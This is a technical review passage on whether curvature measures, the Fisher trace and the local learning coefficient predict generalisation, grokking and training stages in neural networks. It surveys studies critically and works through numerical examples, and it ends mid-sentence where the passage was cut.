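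To test this prediction, they trained the model on one billion tokens with various data mixtures and learning rates. GSM8K accuracy was usually highest with little pretraining data and a high learning rate, but those settings reduced MMLU accuracy. The best compromise had a pretraining share of about 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.00003. The prediction was therefore close, and it required only measurements at the starting checkpoint, without any fine-tuning runs. But the test covers one model and two benchmarks, and the best compromise depends on how much one values mathematics relative to general knowledge.

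Kalra and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo-2's full mid-training mixture. The results suggested a pretraining share of about 0.6, while the developers had chosen 0.47. Nobody has yet trained the model on the suggested mixture to see whether it does better.

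## Whether curvature predicts generalisation at equal loss

A minimum is flat if the loss barely rises when the parameters move a short distance away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. According to the flat-minimum hypothesis, networks at flatter minima generalise better than networks with the same training loss at sharper ones. If that is right, curvature could indicate which of two checkpoints with the same training loss will generalise better.

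A common argument that flat minima generalise better assumes that the minimum of the loss on new data is equally far from the training minimum whatever the curvature. Suppose that this distance is 0.1 along some direction, and that both losses have curvature $h$ there. At the training minimum, the loss on new data is then $h \times 0.1^2/2$ above its lowest value, which is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. If the new data instead add a slope of 1 to the loss, the minimum shifts by $1/h$ and the excess loss is $1/(2h)$. This is 0.5 for a curvature of 1 and 0.005 for a curvature of 100, so the flat minimum has the higher excess loss.

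Whether curvature predicts generalisation at equal loss is an empirical question, and Balsubramani (2026) cites evidence on both sides in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*. In a large comparison of generalisation measures, those based on sharpness did best overall. But in some convex problems, flat minima of the training loss generalise badly while sharp ones generalise as well as possible.

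### Language models with the same pretraining loss

The best evidence for monitoring curvature comes from models trained on artificial text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from a probabilistic grammar, a hidden Markov model (which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each) and an existing language model. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar. They trained models to fill in masked tokens until the loss was close to that limit. Such models make nearly the same predictions, but their internal representations can still differ in how useful they are for other tasks.

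They produced these differences by continuing to train after the loss had levelled off, by using larger models, and by adding a training objective designed to worsen downstream performance without changing the pretraining loss. The table compares the Hessian trace with accuracy on downstream tasks, such as identifying part of a sentence's underlying grammatical structure.

| Comparison at nearly equal loss | Hessian trace | Downstream accuracy |
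|---|---|---|
| Spoiled → ordinary training, grammar text | 19.3 → 8.0 | 50.2% → 55.7% |
| Smaller → larger model, grammar text | 19.8 → 12.6 | 40.4% → 50.5% |
| Earlier → later checkpoint, grammar text | falls | rises by 1.6 points |
| Earlier → later checkpoint, hidden Markov text | falls | rises by 4.0 points |

Raw traces from models of different sizes are hard to compare, so the researchers treated each smaller transformer as a larger one with duplicated parameters.

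Liu and colleagues also explain why training might favour flat minima. Even a perfect language model cannot know the next token for certain, so gradients from individual batches keep pushing its parameters around after the average loss has stopped falling. At the lowest possible loss, the covariance of these pushes equals the Hessian, which makes them strongest in the steepest directions. Over many steps, they move the parameters along the set of equally good minima towards a lower trace:

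$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_\Gamma \operatorname{Tr} H(\theta)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, and $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient restricted to directions in which the loss stays at its minimum. One unit of $t$ corresponds to $1/\eta^2$ training steps, or a million steps at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001. The proof applies to plain stochastic gradient descent in the limit of small learning rates, but the experiments used AdamW.

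A small theoretical model shows how flatness could go together with useful features. A network that has to fill in a missing bracket in a balanced sequence can do so with two neurons, only one active at a time, that compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can also use many random neurons whose contributions mostly cancel, but cancellation increases curvature. For a squared loss with zero error, the Hessian trace is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output. Suppose the output should be 1 and training can adjust both the weights and the activations. One neuron with weight 1 and activation 1 then has a trace of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. Two neurons that produce $1 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = 1$ have a trace of $3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 15$. In the bracket task, the flattest solution is the two-neuron one that compares bracket counts, and it also works on sequences that are not balanced.

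The experiments show a correlation, and the spoiled model is the weakest evidence for it. Its extra objective directly targeted downstream performance, so the higher curvature may have been a side effect. The continued-training result is the most relevant to monitoring because it follows one model after its loss has stopped changing. But real pretraining runs are far from the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching it on real data currently takes too much compute.

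### The same function with different curvature

In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that curvature depends on how a network's parameters are scaled, even when the scaling has no effect on what the network computes. Take a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have a product of 1, so they give the same output for every input, including new ones. When the loss is zero, the Hessian is

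$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, has the same problem because it equals the trace when the other eigenvalue is zero, as it is at both points.

In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the function the network computes. Rescaling of this kind can therefore make a network that generalises well arbitrarily sharp.

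Weight decay can have an effect similar to rescaling a network by hand. In the example, the Hessian trace equals the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay favours a small sum, so it gradually moves $(10, 0.1)$ towards $(1, 1)$. The trace then falls about fiftyfold while the function stays nearly the same. So a falling trace on a loss plateau can look like the drift that Liu and colleagues describe, even if the network has only balanced its weights.

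Later tests of the hypothesis gave mixed results. In 2022 Kaur and colleagues showed that scaling the learning rate and batch size together could change the largest Hessian eigenvalue without affecting generalisation. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues found that measures of sharpness that correct for rescaling often correlated more strongly with training settings, such as the learning rate, than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution.

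Balsubramani measured the rescaling effect in a trained image classifier, a Wide-ResNet with 1.47 million parameters, using the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's leading eigenvalues. This sum varied by 241 across 12 networks trained with different optimisers. Rescaling a single network without changing its function changed the sum by up to 99. A difference of up to 99 between networks trained with two optimisers therefore need not mean that they compute different functions.

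In the same experiments, the answer depended on which networks were compared. The measure of generalisation was the gap between test loss and training loss. In a larger Wide-ResNet, raising the batch size from 128 to 8,192 increased sharpness from 9.3 to 19.0 and widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.306. Training losses differed by only about 12% on average, so this was close to a matched-loss test, and the result agrees with the hypothesis. But 20 copies of another classifier, ResNet-20, trained with the same settings but different random seeds, showed no correlation between curvature and the gap. That test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, so a weaker one is still possible.

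The relationship reversed across optimisers. Lion, which uses only the sign of each parameter's averaged gradient, produced the flattest networks, with a sharpness of 0.6 to 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for networks trained with Adam or momentum. But the Lion networks also had the widest gaps. They fitted the training data most closely, with training losses as low as 0.000006, and their test error was no higher than Adam's. Low curvature and a wide gap may therefore both have come from a very low training loss. Without Lion, eight of the nine correlations between curvature and the gap had the hypothesised sign.

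### Curvature with respect to the outputs

Researchers can avoid the rescaling problem by taking second derivatives with respect to the network's output scores instead of its parameters. This is called function-space curvature. A rescaling that leaves every output unchanged cannot affect it. For cross-entropy loss, the trace of this smaller Hessian for one input is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. With two classes this is $2p(1-p)$, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

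Balsubramani trained 30 copies of ResNet-20 for 50 epochs, with three optimisers, two batch sizes and five seeds for each combination. Rescaling did not change the function-space measures in any of the networks, but the measures' correlation with the generalisation gap changed sign between the two batch sizes. At a batch size of 32, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, so flatter networks had smaller gaps. At a batch size of 8,192, the correlations ranged from −0.60 to −0.76.

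Training loss helps explain the reversal. If the network classifies a training example correctly with loss $\ell$, the trace above lies between $\ell - \ell^2/2$ and $2\ell$. Function-space curvature therefore adds little information when the loss is held equal, although it does solve the rescaling problem. Across the 30 runs, it rose with training loss at both batch sizes. The large-batch runs were still far from fitting their data, with losses between 0.62 and 1.28, and among them a higher training loss went with a smaller gap.

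### The Fisher trace

The largest recent test on language models used the Fisher trace in place of the Hessian trace. To compute it, researchers sample a next token $y$ from the model's own predictions for a context $x$, take the gradient of that token's log-probability and square its length:

$$\operatorname{Tr} F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big\rVert^2$$

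Its connection with curvature follows from differentiating the loss on one token twice:

$$-\nabla^2 \log p = -\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} + (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top$$

Averaging over tokens weights each one by its probability $p$, which cancels the denominator in the first term and leaves the sum of $\nabla^2 p$ over all tokens. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the second term remains, and its trace is the squared gradient length.

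Suppose a model whose only parameter is a logit assigns probability $p = 0.9$ to the first of two outcomes. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for the first outcome and −0.9 for the second. The average squared gradient is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$, which equals $p(1-p)$, the second derivative of the negative log-probability.

In a real network the two traces are equal only if the model's probabilities match those of the data. Otherwise the Fisher trace is a stand-in for curvature. The token used to compute the Fisher trace must come from the model's predictions. Using the token in the text gives a different quantity, which also grows when the model is wrong.

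### Fine-tuned language models

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, compares the Fisher trace with validation loss as a guide to model quality. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customer datasets with different learning rates and batch sizes, updating either all the parameters or only a LoRA adapter. They scored 224 of the resulting models on the task each was trained for, and estimated each model's Fisher trace from 64 sampled tokens.

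Before fine-tuning, the trace's correlation with task scores mostly reflected model size. Across nine base models from the two families, the correlation was −0.90, compared with −0.35 for the loss. But these models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and larger models did better. The researchers had also divided each trace by the number of parameters, so with the same total trace, the 32-billion-parameter model would get a value about 53 times lower than the 0.6-billion one. The correlation between this per-parameter trace and size was −0.95. After the researchers removed the effect of size, the trace's correlation with task scores shrank to about −0.15.

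Size could not cause this problem among the fine-tuned models, but the trace predicted task score poorly. Within each combination of model and fine-tuning method, the correlation between loss and task score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace's correlation with task score was weaker in all four combinations, and it had the wrong sign in Llama with full fine-tuning.

The comparison favoured loss because the customers' evaluations had already been used to select the training examples, so a model that imitated those examples well was likely to score well on the evaluations too. The overall correlations also include models with clearly different losses, so they do not hold loss equal.

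A closer test compared pairs of models whose losses differed by at most 0.01 nats. The flatter model had the better score in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group. The highest share, 17 of 22 pairs, came from Qwen with full fine-tuning. If the pairs were independent, a result like this would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the group had only 32 models, so some appeared in more than one pair, and this was the best result of four. Flatter models may do slightly better on the training task, but an advantage that appears in somewhat more than half of comparisons is of little use for choosing a checkpoint.

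The trace did better at predicting how much general ability the models kept. The researchers compared the best AdamW-trained model with the best Muon-trained model on each of four datasets. Across these eight models, the correlation with IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for the loss. On every dataset, the Muon model was flatter and had the higher IFEval score.

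This result fits the hypothesis as Liu and colleagues tested it, because IFEval measures abilities outside the fine-tuning task, but the evidence is thin. With eight independent models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and these eight are not independent because they form four pairs. Anything else that differs consistently between Muon and AdamW would also correlate with IFEval in the same way. A separate experiment varied the number of epochs instead of the optimiser and found a much weaker correlation of −0.19 between trace and IFEval at fixed loss. In the same runs, trace had a positive correlation of 0.34 with performance on the training task. A rising trace during fine-tuning may therefore be a mild sign of specialisation, which is good or bad depending on what the model is for.

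### A falling trace without better transfer

Sagawa and Kojima measured the Hessian trace while pretraining models on molecules written as strings of symbols. They saved a model with 4.87 million parameters every quarter of an epoch for four epochs, then used each checkpoint to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks. The trace fell almost steadily throughout. But performance after fine-tuning levelled off before the end of the first epoch, and the accuracy of linear probes tended to get worse as pretraining continued. The correlation between the trace and fine-tuned performance was positive for some tasks and negative for others.

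Pretraining loss was also falling throughout, so these checkpoints don't test curvature at equal loss. The experiment does show that the trace, like the loss, can keep improving after the model has stopped becoming more useful. A single number per checkpoint also cannot predict performance on all 36 tasks, because it rises and falls at different times on different tasks. Sagawa and Kojima suggest evaluating checkpoints on a small validation set from the intended task.

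### Curvature before grokking

Grokking offers another test at equal loss, because a network that is about to generalise can have the same near-zero training loss as one that never will. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looks for a warning in the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current parameters $\theta$, the method takes a step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, which leads to $\theta_{AB}$. It then returns to $\theta$ and takes the steps in the opposite order, which leads to $\theta_{BA}$. The defect is

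$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B \rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B \rVert}{\lVert g_A \rVert\,\lVert g_B \rVert},$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian on each batch. One measurement takes four gradient computations and no second derivatives. If the loss had no curvature, both orders would lead to the same place and the defect would be zero.

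Xu trained small transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (the SCAN task) and to track how deeply brackets are nested. An alarm went off when the median of five measurements exceeded both 20 and ten times its initial level. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 bracket runs (the paper's counts differ by one). The lead ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

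The alarm is of little use for predicting when grokking will come, even though these leads look impressive. The table shows runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Task and learning rate | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
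| Brackets, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

In two of the SCAN runs, the alarm went off at the same step, although one network took four times as long to grok as the other. In the bracket runs, the earliest alarm came before the latest grokking.

Xu fitted a power law to the SCAN runs, in which the lead grows as the grokking time to the power 1.18, and interpreted the exponent as a sign that slower runs give proportionally earlier warning. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce nearly the same law. Its lead would be 1,000 steps for a network that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps for one that groks at step 100,000, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17. The real SCAN alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. The fitted law also fails for runs that grok after roughly 40,000 steps, where it gives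 a lead longer than the grokking time itself.

False alarms are a more serious problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applied the defect to modular arithmetic and found that it also grew in networks that never generalised, both on operations they failed to learn and in training without regularisation. The paper concludes that the defect can detect a change in the loss surface but cannot predict whether grokking will follow. Xu reports that curvature grew 30 to 50 times in the runs without grokking, well above the tenfold increase that the alarm requires.

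Part of the rise may come from shrinking gradients alone. If the two batches have curvatures of 1 and 3 along a single direction and both gradients are 0.1, the defect is $(3 \times 0.1 - 1 \times 0.1)/0.1^2 = 20$. If the gradients shrink to 0.01 while the curvatures stay the same, the defect rises to 200. Once a network has memorised its training data, its gradients on that data usually become small, whether or not it will later generalise. It is therefore essential to compare this alarm with the gradient norm.

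Xu also intervened in training to test whether the defect helps cause grokking. In the bracket task, a single push in the direction of the defect brought grokking forward from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. In SCAN, a similar push prevented grokking within the training budget. SCAN runs with repeated small disturbances grokked after about 8,500 steps, while undisturbed runs took 9,500 to 17,500. But undisturbed runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment took only 6,500 to 7,200 steps, so the apparent gain is within ordinary variation. In modular arithmetic, increasing the defect had no effect.

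Suppressing the defect had a more consistent effect, delaying or preventing grokking in all three tasks. However, the method removes or penalises the part of each gradient outside a small set of directions, which restricts learning in general as well as reducing the defect. A useful control would remove an equally large part of the gradient chosen at random.

The flat-minimum hypothesis is about where training ends, so even a reliable rise in curvature before grokking would not confirm it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that sharp minima generalised better in a setting where grokking occurs. It suggests that these networks were simple even though their minima were sharp, since networks that grok modular arithmetic learn a compact rule based on its cyclic structure.

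The loss curve may already contain a warning of grokking that takes less compute to obtain. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) proposed using the frequency spectrum of early oscillations in the loss to predict grokking. One possible explanation in the paper is that the parameters are crossing a valley that is very steep in a few directions and nearly flat in most others, which would make the oscillations an indirect sign of curvature. A high learning rate can also increase oscillations without leading to grokking, so this signal also needs testing on runs that never generalise.

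## The local learning coefficient as a measure of flat directions

The second derivative of the loss at a minimum is zero for an unused parameter, but it can also be zero for a parameter that affects the loss only weakly near the minimum. For example, the losses $w^2$ and $w^4$ both have their minimum at $w = 0$, and both rise by 1 when $w$ moves from 0 to 1. The second derivative at the minimum is 2 for $w^2$ but 0 for $w^4$, the same as for a loss that does not depend on $w$.

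The local learning coefficient distinguishes these cases by how fast the set of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The loss $w^2$ stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$ on an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and $w^4$ does so on an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. For an unused parameter, the interval does not shrink, so the coefficient is 0.

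For a network with many parameters, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, shows that for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer that equals 1 in the examples above. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the theory to the neighborhood of a single minimum and proposed a way to estimate $\lambda$ for large networks.

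### An effective number of parameters

When each parameter contributes its own term to the loss, the coefficients add up. A quadratic loss in $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ can serve as an effective number of parameters. In this count, an unused parameter contributes zero and a parameter with a quartic term contributes one half. For example, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has $\lambda = 1$, which is equivalent to two fully used parameters. The coefficients can't be added this way when parameters interact. The coefficient is 1/2 for $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and 1/4 for $w_1^2 w_2^4$, although the Hessian at the origin is zero in both cases.

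The amount of curvature does not affect the coefficient, which is 1/2 for both $w^2$ and $100w^2$. This avoids the rescaling problem of the Hessian trace. In the earlier example of a network with two multiplied weights, $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ had very different traces, but both have a learning coefficient of 1/2, because one direction changes the product and the other follows the curve where the product stays at 1. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters the coefficient.

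They also describe it as a measure of complexity, but one that depends on the architecture. Their example is a model with a single parameter,

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is a simple rule and $f_2$ a random lookup table. Near $w = 0$, where the model computes the table, the squared error grows as $w^{16}$, so the coefficient is 1/16. At $w = 1$, where it computes the simple rule, the coefficient is 1/2. A lower coefficient therefore need not mean that a network has found a simpler rule.

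### Sampling around a checkpoint

Measuring $V(\epsilon)$ directly is impossible for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameters near the checkpoint and compare their average loss with the checkpoint's own:

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \tau = \frac{n}{\log n}$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. The samples follow a probability density proportional to

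$$\exp\Big(-\tau L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

in which the first term favours low losses and the second keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

A case with one parameter and no second term shows why this works. If the loss is $hw^2/2$, the samples have an average loss of $1/(2\tau)$ whatever the curvature $h$, because higher curvature keeps them closer to the minimum. If the loss is $w^4$, the average is $1/(4\tau)$. Multiplying these averages by $\tau$ gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

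To draw the samples, the method starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly takes a noisy gradient step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{s}{2}\Big[\tau\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big] + \text{noise of variance } s$$

The loss $L_m$ comes from a batch of $m$ examples, so each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step with the same batch size.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices and are among the few deep networks whose coefficient has been derived mathematically. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima found by ordinary training. However, the known values were for the smallest coefficient among all the best minima, which may differ from the coefficient at the minimum being tested. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for sampling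 methods, also constructs parameters whose local coefficient can differ from that smallest value, but calculating the correct answer becomes a bottleneck for larger models. Neither test measures how accurate the estimates are for transformers.

### Settings and failure modes

The step size $s$ matters most. If it is too small, the samples do not spread out far enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the estimate too high or causes the calculation to fail. Each chain of samples must also be long enough for its loss to level off. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate may be much too low, so Lau and colleagues recommend discarding all samples drawn before the loss is flat.

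The choice of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ affects what the estimator measures. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, replaced $n$ with the batch size in the formula for $\tau$, because the original value forces very small steps when the dataset is large. For a two-layer language model they used batches of 100, which gives $\tau = 21.7$, and set $\gamma = 100$. With these settings, a direction of curvature $h$ contributes

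$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau h}{\tau h + \gamma},$$

which is 0.48 for a curvature of 100 but only 0.09 for a curvature of 1. The estimate thus still depends on curvature, and the proof that rescaling makes no difference does not apply to it exactly.

If $\gamma$ is too small, the samples may move to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. The estimate can also be negative if the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. With the settings above, a direction of curvature 1 contributes $-0.05$ instead of 0.09 when its minimum lies 0.2 away from the checkpoint. Most checkpoints during training are not at a minimum, so the theory does not strictly apply to them. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when $\gamma$ was large enough, but they call the explanation an open problem.

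They also found that settings that worked for the final checkpoint could fail on earlier ones. To reduce noise in the curve, they used the same sequence of batches and random disturbances at every checkpoint.

### Stages in two small transformers

The idea of looking for stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution for which

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

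is smallest. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient lower by 10. The first is preferable up to about 9,100 examples and the second after that, so the preferred solution changes suddenly as data accumulate. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown that it must follow the same pattern.

Hoogland and colleagues, who first posted their paper as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, tested the idea on two transformers, a language model with about three million parameters and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned regression from examples in its input. Each input to the smaller model listed pairs of $x$ and $y$ related by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The researchers smoothed each curve of estimated coefficients and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against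 the logarithm of training time was close to zero. They then looked for changes within each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts using token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to look at the previous token |
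| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs while many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same process continues and spreads to earlier layers |

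An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that the same token will follow it this time. Each model also had a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no major change.

The boundaries were fairly reproducible. Five runs of the language model with different random seeds all had the first four stages, and five runs of the regression model had all five. But the number of stages depends on the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for counting a slope as flat. The stages are also long, and the researchers searched each one for changes that might explain it, so some of the matches between stages and changes could be coincidental. The parts of the induction circuit started to work together in the language model's second stage, before the heads showed their characteristic attention patterns.

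The coefficient fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression model's third and fourth stages. A likely cause in the regression model is that weights fell to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters. The coefficient's fall in the language model has no clear explanation.

In the regression model, the first two boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, but the last two were not, and neither were the language model's. Someone watching only the loss would probably have missed these changes, whereas a coefficient curve could have drawn attention to them. Working out what the changes were still took separate tests of behaviour and attention.

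Hoogland and colleagues compared the coefficient with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues only in the regression model, where the Hessian measures showed just one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000, curvature fell while the coefficient was still rising. Curvature began to rise again around step 120,000, close to the third boundary, so a Hessian measure might have helped detect one of the two boundaries that the loss did not show clearly. Hessian measures have not been tested on the language model's stages.

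### Equal training loss

Lau and colleagues also tracked the coefficient in ResNet-18, an image classifier, while varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Training loss reached zero in most runs. Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower coefficients and higher test accuracy. The coefficient therefore differed between networks with the same training loss, but the training settings may have affected the coefficient and accuracy separately. A stronger test would compare networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds, as Balsubramani did for curvature.

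### Individual components and larger models

A coefficient for the whole network does not show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) computes the coefficient by varying only one attention head's parameters at a time. The method can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of text. In two-layer language models, the coefficients of different heads started out similar and then diverged during training. By the end, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching, while those with high coefficients had memorised many short sequences.

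Other researchers have adapted the estimator to new uses. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates the coefficient to how far a model can be compressed. It uses a sampler that adapts its step size to each parameter, and it covers Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

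The most serious criticism is that the samples can move too far from the checkpoint. In a direction that the loss does not constrain, they spread with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 100, which can exceed the size of the weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard sampling in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made $\gamma$ large enough to prevent this, the samples depended almost entirely on the pull towards the checkpoint.

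They therefore accepted only samples that left the model's predictions nearly unchanged. They replaced the loss with the difference between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's own, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They measured all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints. Within the permitted region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. When $\tau/\gamma$ was 10,000, terms beyond the quadratic one typically made up 0.032% of the estimate, so the difference between $w^2$ and $w^4$ that motivates the coefficient barely affected the measurements.

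The result is a count of directions whose curvature exceeds roughly $\gamma/\tau$. The eigenvalues in Pythia-1B have no gap where this threshold would naturally go. Raising $\tau/\gamma$ from 10,000 to a million increased the count about 16-fold, so the count does not give a single effective number of parameters.

Even such a count can reveal changes that barely change the Hessian trace. Suppose one direction has curvature 10,000 and 1,000 others have curvature 1. If those 1,000 become completely flat, the trace falls only from 11,000 to 10,000, but the estimated coefficient with $\tau/\gamma = 10$ falls from 455 to 0.5. This may help explain why the coefficient and the trace disagreed in the regression model, even if no quartic directions were involved.

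Ji and colleagues also tested whether these measurements identify important components. They first intervened on the model to find 26 components involved in matching brackets, without using curvature measurements. For each component, they then correlated changes in the count between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of switching that component off. The median correlation was 0.09 for the 26 bracket-matching components and 0.47 for the other 118. They explain that the bracket-matching components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which a count does not measure.

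Across checkpoints, estimates from the standard sampler had a median correlation of 0.71 with a probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. Most of this agreement came from slow trends over training, since the median correlation was only 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. These results cover one model and one artificial task.

### Computation and calibration

Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps for each checkpoint of their two-layer language model, or 4,000 gradient computations. Measuring all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU. With fewer chains, it took about two hours per training run on a TPU (Google's AI chip). Estimating the Hessian trace from ten random vectors takes about 20 rounds of backpropagation, and critical sharpness takes even less computation. Hoogland and colleagues point out that their method scales better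 than computing the full Hessian, but neither simpler measure requires the full matrix.

In one of the ResNet-18 experiments, each estimate used 3,000 batches of 2,048 images. The network trained on 1,000 batches of 512 images between estimates, so measurement took 12 times as many image passes as training. Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings in a calibration run for each set of experiments and removed the few estimates that were negative or diverged. They advise comparing values only between models that share most of their set-up.

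If the loss is nearly quadratic around a checkpoint, the sampler may be unnecessary. Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of eigenvalues with the Lanczos algorithm and calculated the count from the formula above. They did not have to choose a step size or wait for samples to settle, and they could use the same eigenvalues to calculate the count for every choice of $\tau$ and $\gamma$.

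## Tracking all three signals in one training run

When a probe score, intrinsic dimension or curvature changes alone, the change has several possible explanations. If all three change at the same time, a single event in training becomes a more plausible cause. Aljaafari and colleagues tested this idea in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (2025). They reported a phase transition, or abrupt change, from memorising sentences to representing their structure. In the toolkit paper, they turned the method into software and demonstrated it on one further training run.

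### A corpus with known roles

Natural text rarely comes with a label for every word, so Aljaafari and colleagues generated artificial text with a program called ABSynth. It chooses a type of event, fills the event's roles and writes the result as a sentence of invented words. For instance, "noun2 verb3 noun5" has an agent, an action and a theme (the thing acted on). The researchers used 25,000 such sentences, 80% of them for training, with a vocabulary of 9,000 words. As in natural language, a few words are common and most are rare. ABSynth also controls how predictable each position is, from 0.5 bits of uncertainty where grammar nearly fixes the word to 4.5 bits for optional additions.

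The researchers trained transformers with one, two and three layers and about 110,000, 339,000 and 749,000 parameters. Training lasted 500 epochs, or some 78,500 steps, with measurements every 500 steps. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and averaged it over the layers. Probes read word categories and semantic roles from the hidden states, and a separate test checked whether the model's predicted word belonged to the right category. For curvature, they combined the Hessian trace with the effective rank of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

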